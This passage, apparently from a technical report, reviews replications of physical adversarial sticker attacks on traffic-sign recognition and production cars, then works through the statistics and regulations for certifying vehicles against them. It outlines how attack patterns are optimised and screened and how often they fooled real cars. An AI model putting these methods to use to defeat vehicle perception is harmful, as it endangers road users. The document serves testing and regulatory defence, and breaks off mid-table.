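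The paper concludes that the standard research networks are unusually easy to fool, and recommends testing new attacks on general-purpose image classifiers as well. The recommendation is sound, but the evidence for the comparison is weaker than the table suggests, because the paper tested the five general-purpose networks only digitally, on a stop sign and a speed-limit sign.

### The GRAPHITE replication

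In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for making stickers that fool traffic-sign classifiers (*Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*). They chose it because it came with code and better documentation than most such methods.

GRAPHITE starts with a pattern that usually covers the whole picture and optimises it over 100 simulated views. Once the pattern succeeds in at least 80 per cent of the views, the program removes the regions that contribute least and optimises again. It repeats this until the attack fails, then keeps the last successful pattern.

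Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version from the paper and the code. The paper left out several settings, including the step size, and they found these only as default values in the code. They also had to repair faults in the code. Their altered images then differed from those of the original program by 0.011 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 levels out of 255.

They scored the attack by the share of simulated views in which it succeeded, averaged over many pairs of original and wanted sign:

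| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original implementation | 77.53% |
| Own implementation, original transformations | 75.37% |
| Own implementation, no transformations | 68.44% |
| Own implementation, different transformations | 54.97% |

All four figures come from digitally edited pictures, with no printing or camera involved. The second shows that another team can regenerate the digital result to within about 2 points. The last suggests that the attack is partly fitted to its own set of simulated views, as Hamon and Junklewitz point out. It is not entirely clear what they changed, because the paper's text places the new transformations in the optimisation and a caption places them in the scoring. If the change was in the optimisation, a laboratory that chooses its own transformations makes a weaker pattern, and sharing the finished file would solve the problem. If it was in the scoring,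 the finished pattern itself fails on unfamiliar views, and sharing the file would not help.

In a further digital test, the score started at 0.70. Darkening the picture reduced the score to 0.54, brightening reduced it to 0.35, and changing the perspective reduced it to 0.23. Combining all these kinds of change with shifts in saturation and a slightly rotated, recoloured patch reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.18.

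The researchers then printed patches on ordinary 80-gram office paper and stuck them on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Slightly adjusting the camera's angle and direction was enough to change whether the attack worked. Distance also had a strong effect, but the attack was fairly robust to changes in the artificial light. The researchers did not reach a stable procedure for producing working patches.

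The finding that light mattered less than angle should not guide a test protocol on its own. Hamon and Junklewitz describe their physical tests as qualitative and give neither lux values nor a count of successes. In their own digital test, extra brightness halved the score, and in the Schack study overexposure stopped a printed patch from working. Hamon and Junklewitz's lamps may never have made the picture bright enough to show such an effect. They also name their camera as a Canon EOS 300, which is a film camera, but they probably used the digital EOS 300D.

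Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such attacks would take considerable knowledge and resources on real roads. That conclusion is reasonable for a team with expertise and limited time, and it matters for judging how likely an attack is. But it is weak evidence that GRAPHITE cannot work in print, because they placed the patches by hand and report no colour measurements of the office paper. The attack may have failed because of the printing or placement rather than the method.

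*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett et al., 2022) reports similar difficulty with patches viewed from above. Printed patches placed in desert scenes were far harder to make work than under the conditions of earlier studies. The study tested a harder setting and did not exactly repeat any one published attack, so its result limits how far earlier successes extend but does not contradict them.

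### Three attacks remade without code

Wang and colleagues wanted to test three published hiding attacks on production cars, and found that none of them had public code. One was the 2018 detector attack of Eykholt and colleagues. The others were *Seeing isn't Believing*, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three from the papers and consulted the original authors. They compared the results on the models that the original papers had attacked, and later measured how well the attacks transferred to six other detectors:

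| Attack | Published rate | Remade rate | Published transfer rate | Remade transfer rate, mean of six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

Two of the rates from the repeated tests are within 3 points of the published ones. The third is 24 points higher, which is as much a failure to reproduce the published rate as a result 24 points lower would be. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to settings and training images that they could not copy exactly.

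The transfer rates agree less well. Wang and colleagues call them very similar to the published ones on average, but the averages (39.1 against 51.6 per cent) hide large differences in both directions. The Eykholt attack transferred more than twice as well as originally reported, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* less than half as well. The results do not contradict each other, because the target detectors were different, but they show that a published transfer rate is a poor predictor of transfer to other models.

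Even the close matches need some caution. Wang and colleagues say they used the original distances to get the 60.5 per cent, and the 2018 videos began 9 metres from the sign. Yet their results by distance, for the same method and detector, never exceed 41.8 per cent within 10 metres. For *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, their results by distance average 47.5 per cent and never exceed 88.9 per cent in any range up to 30 metres, so no average of those ranges could give 98.7 per cent. The two sets of figures probably come from different footage, prints or counting rules, and a third laboratory would not know which set to try to reproduce.

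### Four production cars

For the car trials, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they label the cars C1 to C4 without saying which is which. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The team could not inspect the cars' software, so it computed each of three attacks on two stand-in models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This gives 30 combinations across the five pairs.

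The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each drive started about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than the car normally detected it, and the car approached at 5 miles an hour. With unaltered signs, every car displayed the sign in all three runs. The signs were temporary, so the cars could not have got them from a map.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, each in all three runs, although three identical runs still leave room for a much lower true rate. Both involved C2 and a stop sign:

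| Attack | Computed on YOLO v5 | Computed on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each attack succeeded completely with one stand-in model and failed completely with another, but the two attacks worked with different models. A laboratory that tried only one stand-in would have found one working attack and missed the other. C2 also displayed the speed-limit sign in every run, so a car's result for one type of sign does not apply to another.

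*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had reported success against a production car, but its attacks failed in all ten of their combinations here. This does not refute the original claim, because the original car is unknown and may not have been among the four. The evidence for that claim was weak, however, since the paper's authors had tried each attack on the car only once, as they confirmed to Wang and colleagues.

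The team compares its overall success rate on cars, 6.67 per cent, with the average published transfer rate of 51.6 per cent. The published rates are shares of frames, while the car rate is a system-level result. Because some cars keep detected signs in memory, part of the gap would appear even if every attack had replicated perfectly.

Memory cannot fully explain these results. C1 was the only car that did not remember signs, yet it resisted all six combinations tried on it. Both successful attacks were on C2, which did remember signs. The results must also depend on what the cars' detectors recognise, which nobody outside the manufacturers can inspect.

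The 30 combinations also used only 12 attack signs, because the team showed the same designs to several cars. One bad print could therefore have caused three of the failures. The comparison with the published rates does not rule this out, because it used the models from the original papers. Only one of those models, YOLO v5, also served as a stand-in for the car trials.

### A more successful trial on one car

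Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), at the car electronics supplier Harman, reported a much higher rate in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They tried to make a production car misread speed-limit signs. They modified the DARTS method, for example by drawing new random views at every step of the optimisation and keeping the patterns to shades of grey.

The team initially guessed that fewer than 5 per cent of the patterns would transfer. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. They then ran the photographs through a different classifier from the one used to make the patterns. About 100 candidates were misclassified in more than 90 per cent of the views in which the classifier identified the clean sign correctly. The team chose a smaller set of these by hand,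 printed the signs at full size and drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour, over several hours of changing light.

About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap, which matches the consistency Wang and colleagues found on C2. However, the 40 per cent applies to a heavily selected group, because the television test had already removed the other candidates. If the team printed 40 signs and 16 worked, that would be about 1 per cent of the 1,500 candidates. Some of the candidates removed by the television test might also have worked on the car.

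The studies also counted successes differently. Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failed attack if the car displayed nothing, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. Wang and colleagues, who were trying to hide signs, would have counted the same result as a success. Morgulis and colleagues also counted a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers more than 800 metres in that time, so a freeze could affect its response to the next signs on the track.

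The two trials are therefore compatible. A manufacturer should expect a determined attacker with a screening method to find some signs that repeatedly fool a given car, but should not expect the same of a single printed copy of a published attack.

### Where the failures came from

| Attack | Regenerating the pattern | Print on the intended model | Print on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 stop signs | Succeeded in a similar form | 100% on a retrained LISA-CNN | No clear effect on two detectors |
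| GRAPHITE | Within about 2 points, digitally | Unstable, no rate given | Not tested |
| Three hiding attacks | Within 3 points for two, 24 points higher for one | Rates disagree between measurements | 2 of 30 combinations on cars |
| DARTS, extended | Succeeded with changes | No rate given | About 40% of selected signs on one car |

Missing code harmed these results the least. Hamon and Junklewitz, and Wang and colleagues, regenerated working patterns without complete code, although doing so took extra time and may explain part of the 24-point difference. Code would still help a test laboratory, which needs the same pattern that other laboratories use and not just one that works, but the finished image file would help more.

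Physical conditions explain the unstable GRAPHITE prints and the outdoor losses in 2018, and probably also why the CNN-STN sign worked only on the computer. The 2017 signs did not affect detectors because the target was different, which is also the most likely reason for most of the failures on cars.

The published results for cars do not firmly separate the effect of test conditions from the effect of the model, because the split depends on which change is counted first. The 2018 stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 85.0 per cent of indoor frames and from Faster R-CNN in 18.9 per cent of outdoor frames, a loss of 66.1 points. If the move outdoors is counted first, it accounts for 21.5 points and the change of model for 44.6. If the change of model is counted first, it accounts for 26.1 points and the move outdoors for 40.0. All four measurements are needed to show that the two causes reinforce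 each other.

A laboratory cannot take all four measurements on a closed production system, but on every drive it can mount a reference camera beside the car's own and run the footage through the model used to compute the pattern. If that model misses the sign while the car displays it, the pattern was working and the car resisted it. If both recognise the sign, the attack failed because of the print or the conditions, and the drive gives no evidence that the car is robust.

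## How many runs a pass/fail verdict needs

A vehicle that resists an attack on every test drive may still fail on the next one. The number of independent drives determines how high the attack's true success rate could still be.

### Exact bounds from a few runs

Suppose an attack has the same probability p of succeeding on every drive, and no drive affects another. The number of successes in n drives then follows the binomial distribution. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur only 5 per cent of the time. The lower bound is the value at which a result as high as the observed one, or higher, would be equally rare. These are called exact or Clopper–Pearson bounds, and they are simple when every drive ends the same way:

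no successes in n drives: p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n successes in n drives: p > 0.05^(1/n)

Three successes in three drives show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the attack's true success rate is above about 37 per cent, and three failures show only that it is below about 63 per cent. An attack that works on 60 per cent of drives will fail every drive in about one in 16 three-drive tests.

To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, the laboratory needs enough drives without a success that 0.95ⁿ falls to 0.05 or less, which takes 59. If it allows one or two successes, it needs more drives:

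| Successes allowed | Drives to show a rate below 20% | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% | Chance that a vehicle with a true rate of 1% passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The last column shows the drawback of the shortest test. A vehicle that the attack fools on 1 per cent of drives is well within the 5 per cent limit, but it has a 45 per cent chance of failing the 59-drive test.

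The laboratory has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 59 drives, sees one successful attack and then extends the test to 93, it gives the vehicle two chances to pass. A vehicle with a true attack success rate of exactly 5 per cent would then pass 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

Fifty-nine drives are feasible for one sign and one car. Wang and colleagues needed just over two hours per car to drive past each of 14 signs three times, or about three minutes a drive including sign changes. At that pace, 59 drives take about three hours, the length of the afternoon period in which they tested. Testing a control artefact takes another 59 drives, so the laboratory would have to spread all 118 over two afternoons in random order.

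### Identical results and statistical significance

In those car trials, the three runs of each combination all gave the same result. Wang and colleagues write that the significance of each result "cannot be calculated" because its variance is zero, and that more runs might not help if the outcomes stayed the same.

If all three drives give the same result, the sample variance is zero, so tests that divide by the sample standard deviation, such as the t-test, cannot be used. The true variance may not be zero. For a yes-or-no outcome with true rate p, it is p(1 − p), which is zero only if the attack always works or never does, and three drives cannot establish that. An exact binomial test can still be used because it does not depend on the sample variance.

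For example, the attack of Eykholt and colleagues had a published transfer rate of 18.9 per cent and hid a stop sign from one car in three drives out of three. If the true rate per drive were 18.9 per cent, the probability of three successes would be 0.189³, or 0.7 per cent. But the team tried this attack in ten combinations, and the chance that at least one would succeed three times by luck is about 6.5 per cent, so the result is weaker evidence of a higher rate on this car than the 0.7 per cent suggests. The comparison is also rough because the published figure counts frames, not drives.

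Comparing the altered sign with the clean one gives a similar answer. The car displayed the clean sign in all three runs and the altered sign in none of its three. If the stickers had no effect, all three misses would fall on the altered sign in 1 of 20 equally likely arrangements of the results. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is therefore 0.05, the lowest possible with three runs per sign.

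Wang and colleagues also argue that identical outcomes match the hypothesis perfectly and so confirm it. This is wrong for small samples. Three failures in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate of zero, but a rate of 30 per cent would also produce them about a third of the time. They note that 30 attempts are commonly recommended. Thirty failures in a row would lower the upper bound on the success rate from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent, even though the sample variance would still be zero.

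### The physical test in the decal study

Shrestha and colleagues reported their physical result as an upper bound, which is more informative than saying that the attack failed. They printed the decal made from measured printer colours, put it on two die-cast vehicles, and photographed 24 pairs of clean and altered vehicles under three lighting conditions. In 21 pairs, the effective altitude (the camera distance scaled up to a full-size vehicle) lay within the range they had simulated. The detector found the clean vehicle in all 21 pairs and never lost it when the decal was in place. The upper bound is

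1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The simulated success rate for comparable views was 0.121, which is below the bound, so the physical test does not exclude it. If the decal worked as well in print as in simulation, 21 independent pairs would still contain no success about 7 per cent of the time. Shrestha and colleagues correctly conclude that they did not detect the attack in print and could not tell whether it had weakened.

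The bound is probably too low, because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses. Shrestha and colleagues allow for this when they analyse the detector's confidence, but they calculate the bound with n = 21. If pairs from the same pose always gave the same result, n would be 7 and the bound would be 0.35. The true bound lies between that and the one they calculated.

The detector also found the clean vehicle in two of the three pairs outside the altitude range. In one of those two, the decal succeeded, lowering the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues say they excluded the three pairs because of their altitude and not their outcome, which is fair because the simulated attack works much better from low altitude. Including the two usable pairs would give one success in 23 and raise the bound to 0.19. A certification protocol should fix the permitted altitude range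 before anyone sees a result, so that nobody has to rely on the laboratory's explanation.

Recording the drop in confidence gives more information than a yes-or-no result, but when there are few poses, a single pose can still dominate the average. The average drop was 0.024, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.001 to 0.067. One pose, with a drop of 0.150, accounted for nearly all of it. Without that pose, the average was 0.003.

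Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take about 100 usable pairs at a fixed geometry. In principle, 24 independent pairs without a success would exclude 0.121. Using 100 pairs allows for dependence between them, but it will not help much if the laboratory takes them all from one pose without remounting the decal or changing the light.

### Why frames are not independent trials

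A video of one approach to a sign can contain hundreds of frames, all showing the same print under almost the same light. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Treating each frame as a separate trial therefore makes a result look far more certain than it is.

The design effect, a correction from survey statistics, estimates by how much:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

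Here m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between drives. If ρ is 0, frames from the same drive are no more alike than frames from different drives, and if ρ is 1, all frames in a drive give the same result. Dividing the total number of frames by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials.

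Take ten drives with 400 frames each and a ρ of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.3, or 120.7, so the 4,000 frames are worth about 33 independent trials. With an observed success rate of 40 per cent, the standard error is 8.5 percentage points, whereas counting every frame as independent gives 0.8. The same calculation for other values gives these effective numbers of trials from ten drives:

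| Frames per drive | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 69 | 27 | 12 |
| 100 | 168 | 33 | 12 |
| 400 | 191 | 33 | 12 |

The effective number of trials cannot exceed the number of drives divided by ρ, however many frames the camera records. Raising the frame rate therefore soon stops helping, while doubling the number of drives always doubles the effective number of trials.

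The formula assumes that any two frames from a drive are equally correlated, although neighbouring frames are usually more alike than distant ones. It also needs a good estimate of ρ, which ten drives may not provide. A laboratory can avoid both problems by calculating one success rate per drive and analysing the ten rates. A laboratory with only one drive cannot estimate ρ, so the 247 indoor frames of the stickered sign in the 2018 detector study may amount to a single trial.

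Repeated drives can be correlated too. The car trials had 90 drives, but the three drives in each combination always had the same result, so the observed ρ is 1, the design effect is 3 and the effective sample size is 30. Six successes in 90 independent drives would put the upper bound on the overall success rate at 13 per cent, but the equivalent two in 30 raises it to 20 per cent. The attacks shared signs and cars, so the effective sample size is probably below 30.

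Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, describe the same weakness in robot testing. Standard repeatability tests treat every trial as an independent draw from the same distribution, but real robots drift as they repeat a movement. The team ran the same positioning test three times on an industrial arm and on a humanoid robot. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 millimetres and barely varied between tests, while the humanoid's changed substantially. A procedure that is repeatable for one product may therefore not be for another.

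They also examined a method that estimates the crash risk of an automated driving system and stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Pairs of runs with the same code on the same system gave clearly different estimates. An interval describes the likely error of one estimate. Two laboratories can both reach the target width and still disagree about whether the system meets a limit that lies between their results.

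**Uncertainty of a net rate.** In the worked test record in the section on controlled tests, only the attack board caused an error in b = 35 sets, only the control board did in c = 3, and the number of usable sets was n = 114. The standard error of the net rate is approximately

√[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

or 4.7 percentage points. The net attack success of 28.1 points therefore has a 95 per cent interval from about 19 to 37, if the sets are independent. The 12 positions recur in every round, so the laboratory should also calculate a net rate for each round and check how much the ten rates vary.

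### Variance within and between laboratories

ISO 5725 separates random error from laboratory bias by comparing the scatter of repeat results within each laboratory with the scatter of the laboratories' averages.

The following figures are invented. Five laboratories test the same car with the same attack in four sessions each, and calculate the net attack success in percentage points:

| Laboratory | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Average |
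|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| B | 35 | 31 | 37 | 33 | 34 |
| C | 18 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| D | 29 | 33 | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| E | 40 | 36 | 41 | 43 | 40 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Square each session's difference from its laboratory's average and add the squares. The total is 84. Dividing by 15 (three degrees of freedom in each of five laboratories) gives the repeatability variance, s_r² = 5.6, and a standard deviation of 2.4 points.
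2. Calculate the variance of the five averages, which is 63.5. Part of this comes from random error, because each average rests on only four sessions. Subtracting 5.6/4 leaves the between-laboratory variance, s_L² = 62.1, and a standard deviation of 7.9 points.
3. Add the two. The reproducibility variance is s_R² = 67.7, and its square root is 8.2 points.

Differences between laboratories account for 92 per cent of the variance. A single laboratory that averages n sessions has a standard uncertainty of √(62.1 + 5.6/n), which is 8.2 points for one session, 8.0 for four and 7.9 for a hundred. Twenty sessions at one laboratory would give an uncertainty of 7.9 points, but splitting them equally among five laboratories would reduce it to 3.6.

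ISO also uses a reproducibility limit of about 2.8 times s_R. Single results from two laboratories should differ by more than this only about 5 per cent of the time. In the example the limit is 23 points, so results of 15 per cent in one laboratory and 35 per cent in another would be within it.

Five laboratories give only a rough estimate of how much laboratories in general differ. The 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation of their averages runs from about 5 to 23 points. A regulator that set limits from one small trial might later find that laboratories disagreed much more than it had assumed.

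Laboratories can reduce the between-laboratory part only by finding its causes, for example through the successive rounds of the interlaboratory trial described earlier.

### Guard bands and the two risks

A vehicle near the legal limit may pass in one laboratory and fail in another. *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (JCGM 106, 2012) covers such decisions. Consumer's risk is the probability of accepting an item that does not meet the requirement, and producer's risk is the probability of rejecting one that does. A guard band is the margin between the legal limit and the stricter or looser limit that the tester applies.

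Suppose the law allows a net attack success of up to 20 per cent, and the measurement has standard uncertainty u. To keep the chance of passing a vehicle just over the limit to 5 per cent, the tester subtracts a guard band of 1.645u. With the uncertainties from the invented example, the chances of passing are:

| Test | Highest result that passes | Vehicle with a true rate of 10% passes | Vehicle with a true rate of 25% passes |
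|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, no guard band | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| One laboratory, guard band | 6.9% | 35% | 1% |
| Five laboratories, no guard band | 20% | Over 99% | 8% |
| Five laboratories, guard band | 14.1% | 88% | 0.1% |

With one laboratory, the guard band nearly eliminates the risk of passing a bad vehicle, but it fails about two in three good ones. If 90 of 100 models have a true rate of 10 per cent and the other 10 have a rate of 25 per cent, adding the guard band cuts the number of bad models that pass from about 3 to almost none, but raises the number of good models that fail from about 9 to 59. Manufacturers would be unlikely to accept such a test for long. Only reducing the uncertainty lowers both the risk of passing bad models and the risk of failing good ones.

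If the legal limit were 10 per cent, the single-laboratory guard band of 13 points would exceed the limit. A vehicle would need a negative net rate to pass, meaning the control fooled it more often than the attack did. The factor 1.645 applies only if the laboratory knows u well. If u is estimated from only five laboratories, the factor rises to 2.13 and the guard band to 17 points.

A guard band can also favour the manufacturer. An authority ordering a recall has to show that the vehicle breaks the rule, so it may act only when a result exceeds the limit by 1.645u. The law should state which side bears the uncertainty, because otherwise the same result can lead to opposite conclusions in the approval test and the recall test.

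The binomial plans in the first table already contain a guard band. A vehicle with two successful attacks in 59 drives fails, even though the observed rate of 3.4 per cent is below the 5 per cent limit. This margin covers only random error. If most laboratories would find a rate of 9 per cent, the vehicle has a 0.4 per cent chance of passing 59 drives at one of them. At a laboratory whose faded print lowers the rate to 1 per cent, the chance is 55 per cent.

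### Repeat runs in braking approval

Vehicle regulations use far fewer runs to account for random failures. UN Regulation No. 152 appears to require two successful runs in each test scenario and to allow a third if one of the first two fails. An approval authority should check the wording in the series of amendments it applies, because countries adopt the regulation at different times and sometimes change it.

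Let p be the chance that the system fails a run, and q = 1 − p. The vehicle passes both initial runs with probability q². It passes exactly one with probability 2pq, and then passes the third with probability q. Adding the two routes gives

q² + 2pq² = q²(1 + 2p)

The table compares this rule with three others, including the five passes in seven runs that carmakers suggested for the American standard:

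| Chance of failing a run | One run | Two runs, no repeat | Third run allowed | Five of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 90.3% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 78.4% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 22.7% |

Allowing a third run makes a good system less likely to fail the test because of an occasional failure. When two successes are required, a system that fails one run in twenty would fail almost 10 per cent of tests without a repeat, but fails fewer than 1 per cent under the repeat rule. However, a system that fails one run in five still passes the test nine times out of ten. Two successes in two runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 78 per cent.

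Adding scenarios makes the whole test stricter. A vehicle that fails one run in ten has a 0.972 chance of passing each scenario under the repeat rule, so its chance of passing 20 scenarios is 0.972²⁰, or 57 per cent. A cap on the total number of failed runs would lower this further. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a consultation draft that includes the UN text as an appendix, would apply the car, pedestrian and bicycle requirements to all vehicles it covers, instead of only to those submitted for each scenario. Two countries with the same repeat rule can therefore have approval tests that differ in strictness.

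All these figures assume that runs are independent. If a sticker either always fools a car or never does, as the car trials suggest, a third run will nearly always give the same result as the first two. The laboratory would then learn little about the attack by repeating the drive, and more by using a new print or testing on another day. A faulty print or poor light could also turn a failure into a pass on a repeat run, so the laboratory should apply the same repeat rule to runs that the vehicle passed.

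The American standard, FMVSS 127, requires the vehicle to avoid contact. Carmakers petitioned for several attempts, pointing out that FMVSS 135, the standard for ordinary brakes, allows them for some requirements. NHTSA refused in 2024, saying that the two kinds of test are different and that passing without repeats is practicable. It also declined to limit the number of tests on one vehicle. A car that fails one run in a hundred has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without contact, but only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100. The strictness of the standard therefore depends partly on how many runs NHTSA chooses to do.

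NHTSA's results show how uncertain a verdict based on a few runs can be. In one test, both cars travel at 80 kilometres an hour, 12 metres apart, and the car in front brakes. One vehicle avoided contact in every trial and another in two of five. The exact two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the second vehicle's true rate of avoiding contact runs from 5 to 85 per cent. NHTSA cites both results as evidence that the requirement is practicable. They show that some cars can avoid contact in this test, but two successes in five are weak evidence that a car could do so reliably.

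The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that variation between vehicles and test sites forces manufacturers to design in a larger margin. It cited NHTSA research on three vehicles in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.7 metres in that time. NHTSA replied that manufacturers control the variation between their vehicles and that the standard specifies the test conditions. In effect, manufacturers have to provide the guard band themselves by designing cars that stop well short of the target.

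This approach may suit braking distance, which engineers can measure and improve by a known amount. A manufacturer cannot add a comparable margin against an unknown sticker, because a change that protects against one pattern may not protect against another.

According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA proposed on 24 November 2026 to move the standard's deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small-volume manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes the extension as already granted, but it reports on a notice of proposed rulemaking, so the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

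NHTSA now says it is uncertain whether the fleet can comply in time, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. This is a clear shift from its 2024 position. CollisionWeek reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models found difficulties at high speeds and in low light. The proposal would clarify the permitted test speed tolerances, but FenderBender does not list repeat runs among the changes. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that NHTSA is also asking for comments on technical amendments, so repeat runs could still return.

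The Alliance has also challenged the standard in court. The court suspended the case in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule, and the case was still pending when NHTSA made its proposal (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

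## Whether published attacks can serve as pass/fail criteria

A regulator could choose a set of published attacks, print each one to a fixed specification, and fail a vehicle if the attacks fool it more often than a stated limit allows. Current vehicle rules do not use such a test, though it would be cheap and easy to explain.

### What current rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the European Union and many other countries. The manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, a company-wide process for finding and treating threats. Auditors recertify this process every three years, with additional annual checks, according to Audi (2025). For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, add countermeasures and test them sufficiently. The regulation does not specify how much testing is sufficient or what result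 counts as a pass.

It is debatable whether the regulation covers a sticker on a road sign. It defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes tampering with a sensor's readings, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, but does not mention altered road signs. A manufacturer could treat a stickered sign as a cyber threat or as an unusual road scene that belongs to ordinary safety work.

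Approval authorities can use different assessment methods. A guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs tells an authority to upload its cybersecurity information at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, and again whenever it changes its methods or criteria. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. Countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could take its vehicle to the authority with the easiest test.

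ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. It defines requirements relevant to Regulation No. 155, according to *Automotive Cyber Security*, a position paper from the German car industry association VDA. Under the standard, engineers rate the damage each threat could do and how feasible the attack is, then combine the ratings into a risk value. The manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Two engineers could rate a sticker attack quite differently, because anyone can put up a sticker but computing the pattern takes expertise. The risk value is a judgement and does not require a measured success rate.

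ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Under it, the developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle, and gathers evidence that the component meets them. The developer therefore sets any numerical target.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to make a model err. It gives no figure for "appropriate". The article does not apply directly to vehicles, because Article 2 exempts products under EU vehicle-approval law from most of the act, but the European Commission must take Article 15 and related requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the existing sector rules did not explicitly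 address AI-specific risks.

The newest rules cover automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to the security company AUTOCRYPT in *The UN GTR for ADS*. They are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that do not use UN type approval. Both require a safety case, a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

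In *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a co-chair explains that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no single performance metric in the draft Global Technical Regulation. A numerical limit for sticker attacks would not fit this approach well. Authorities can still run confirmatory tests, and UNECE planned to take draft guidance on them to a session in September 2026.

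The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. They have six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will not cover a car that only displays signs to its driver.

None of these rules sets a numerical limit for physical attacks. The manufacturer chooses the targets, and the authority or assessor judges whether the evidence is convincing.

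### The BSI and ZF audit project

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the car parts supplier ZF have tried to write more specific criteria. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the summary of their first joint project, said that standards for AI-specific risks in vehicles were still missing. The team proposed 50 requirements, partly adapted from the functional safety standard ISO 26262. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues tried three of them on a traffic-sign classifier in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*.

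The team considered ten driving functions and chose sign recognition mainly because it was the easiest to test, although its safety relevance was low. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on 43 types of German sign. On ordinary pictures it was more than 99 per cent accurate, according to von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*. For each requirement, the auditor chose any parameters, described the procedure and gave a verdict:

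| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
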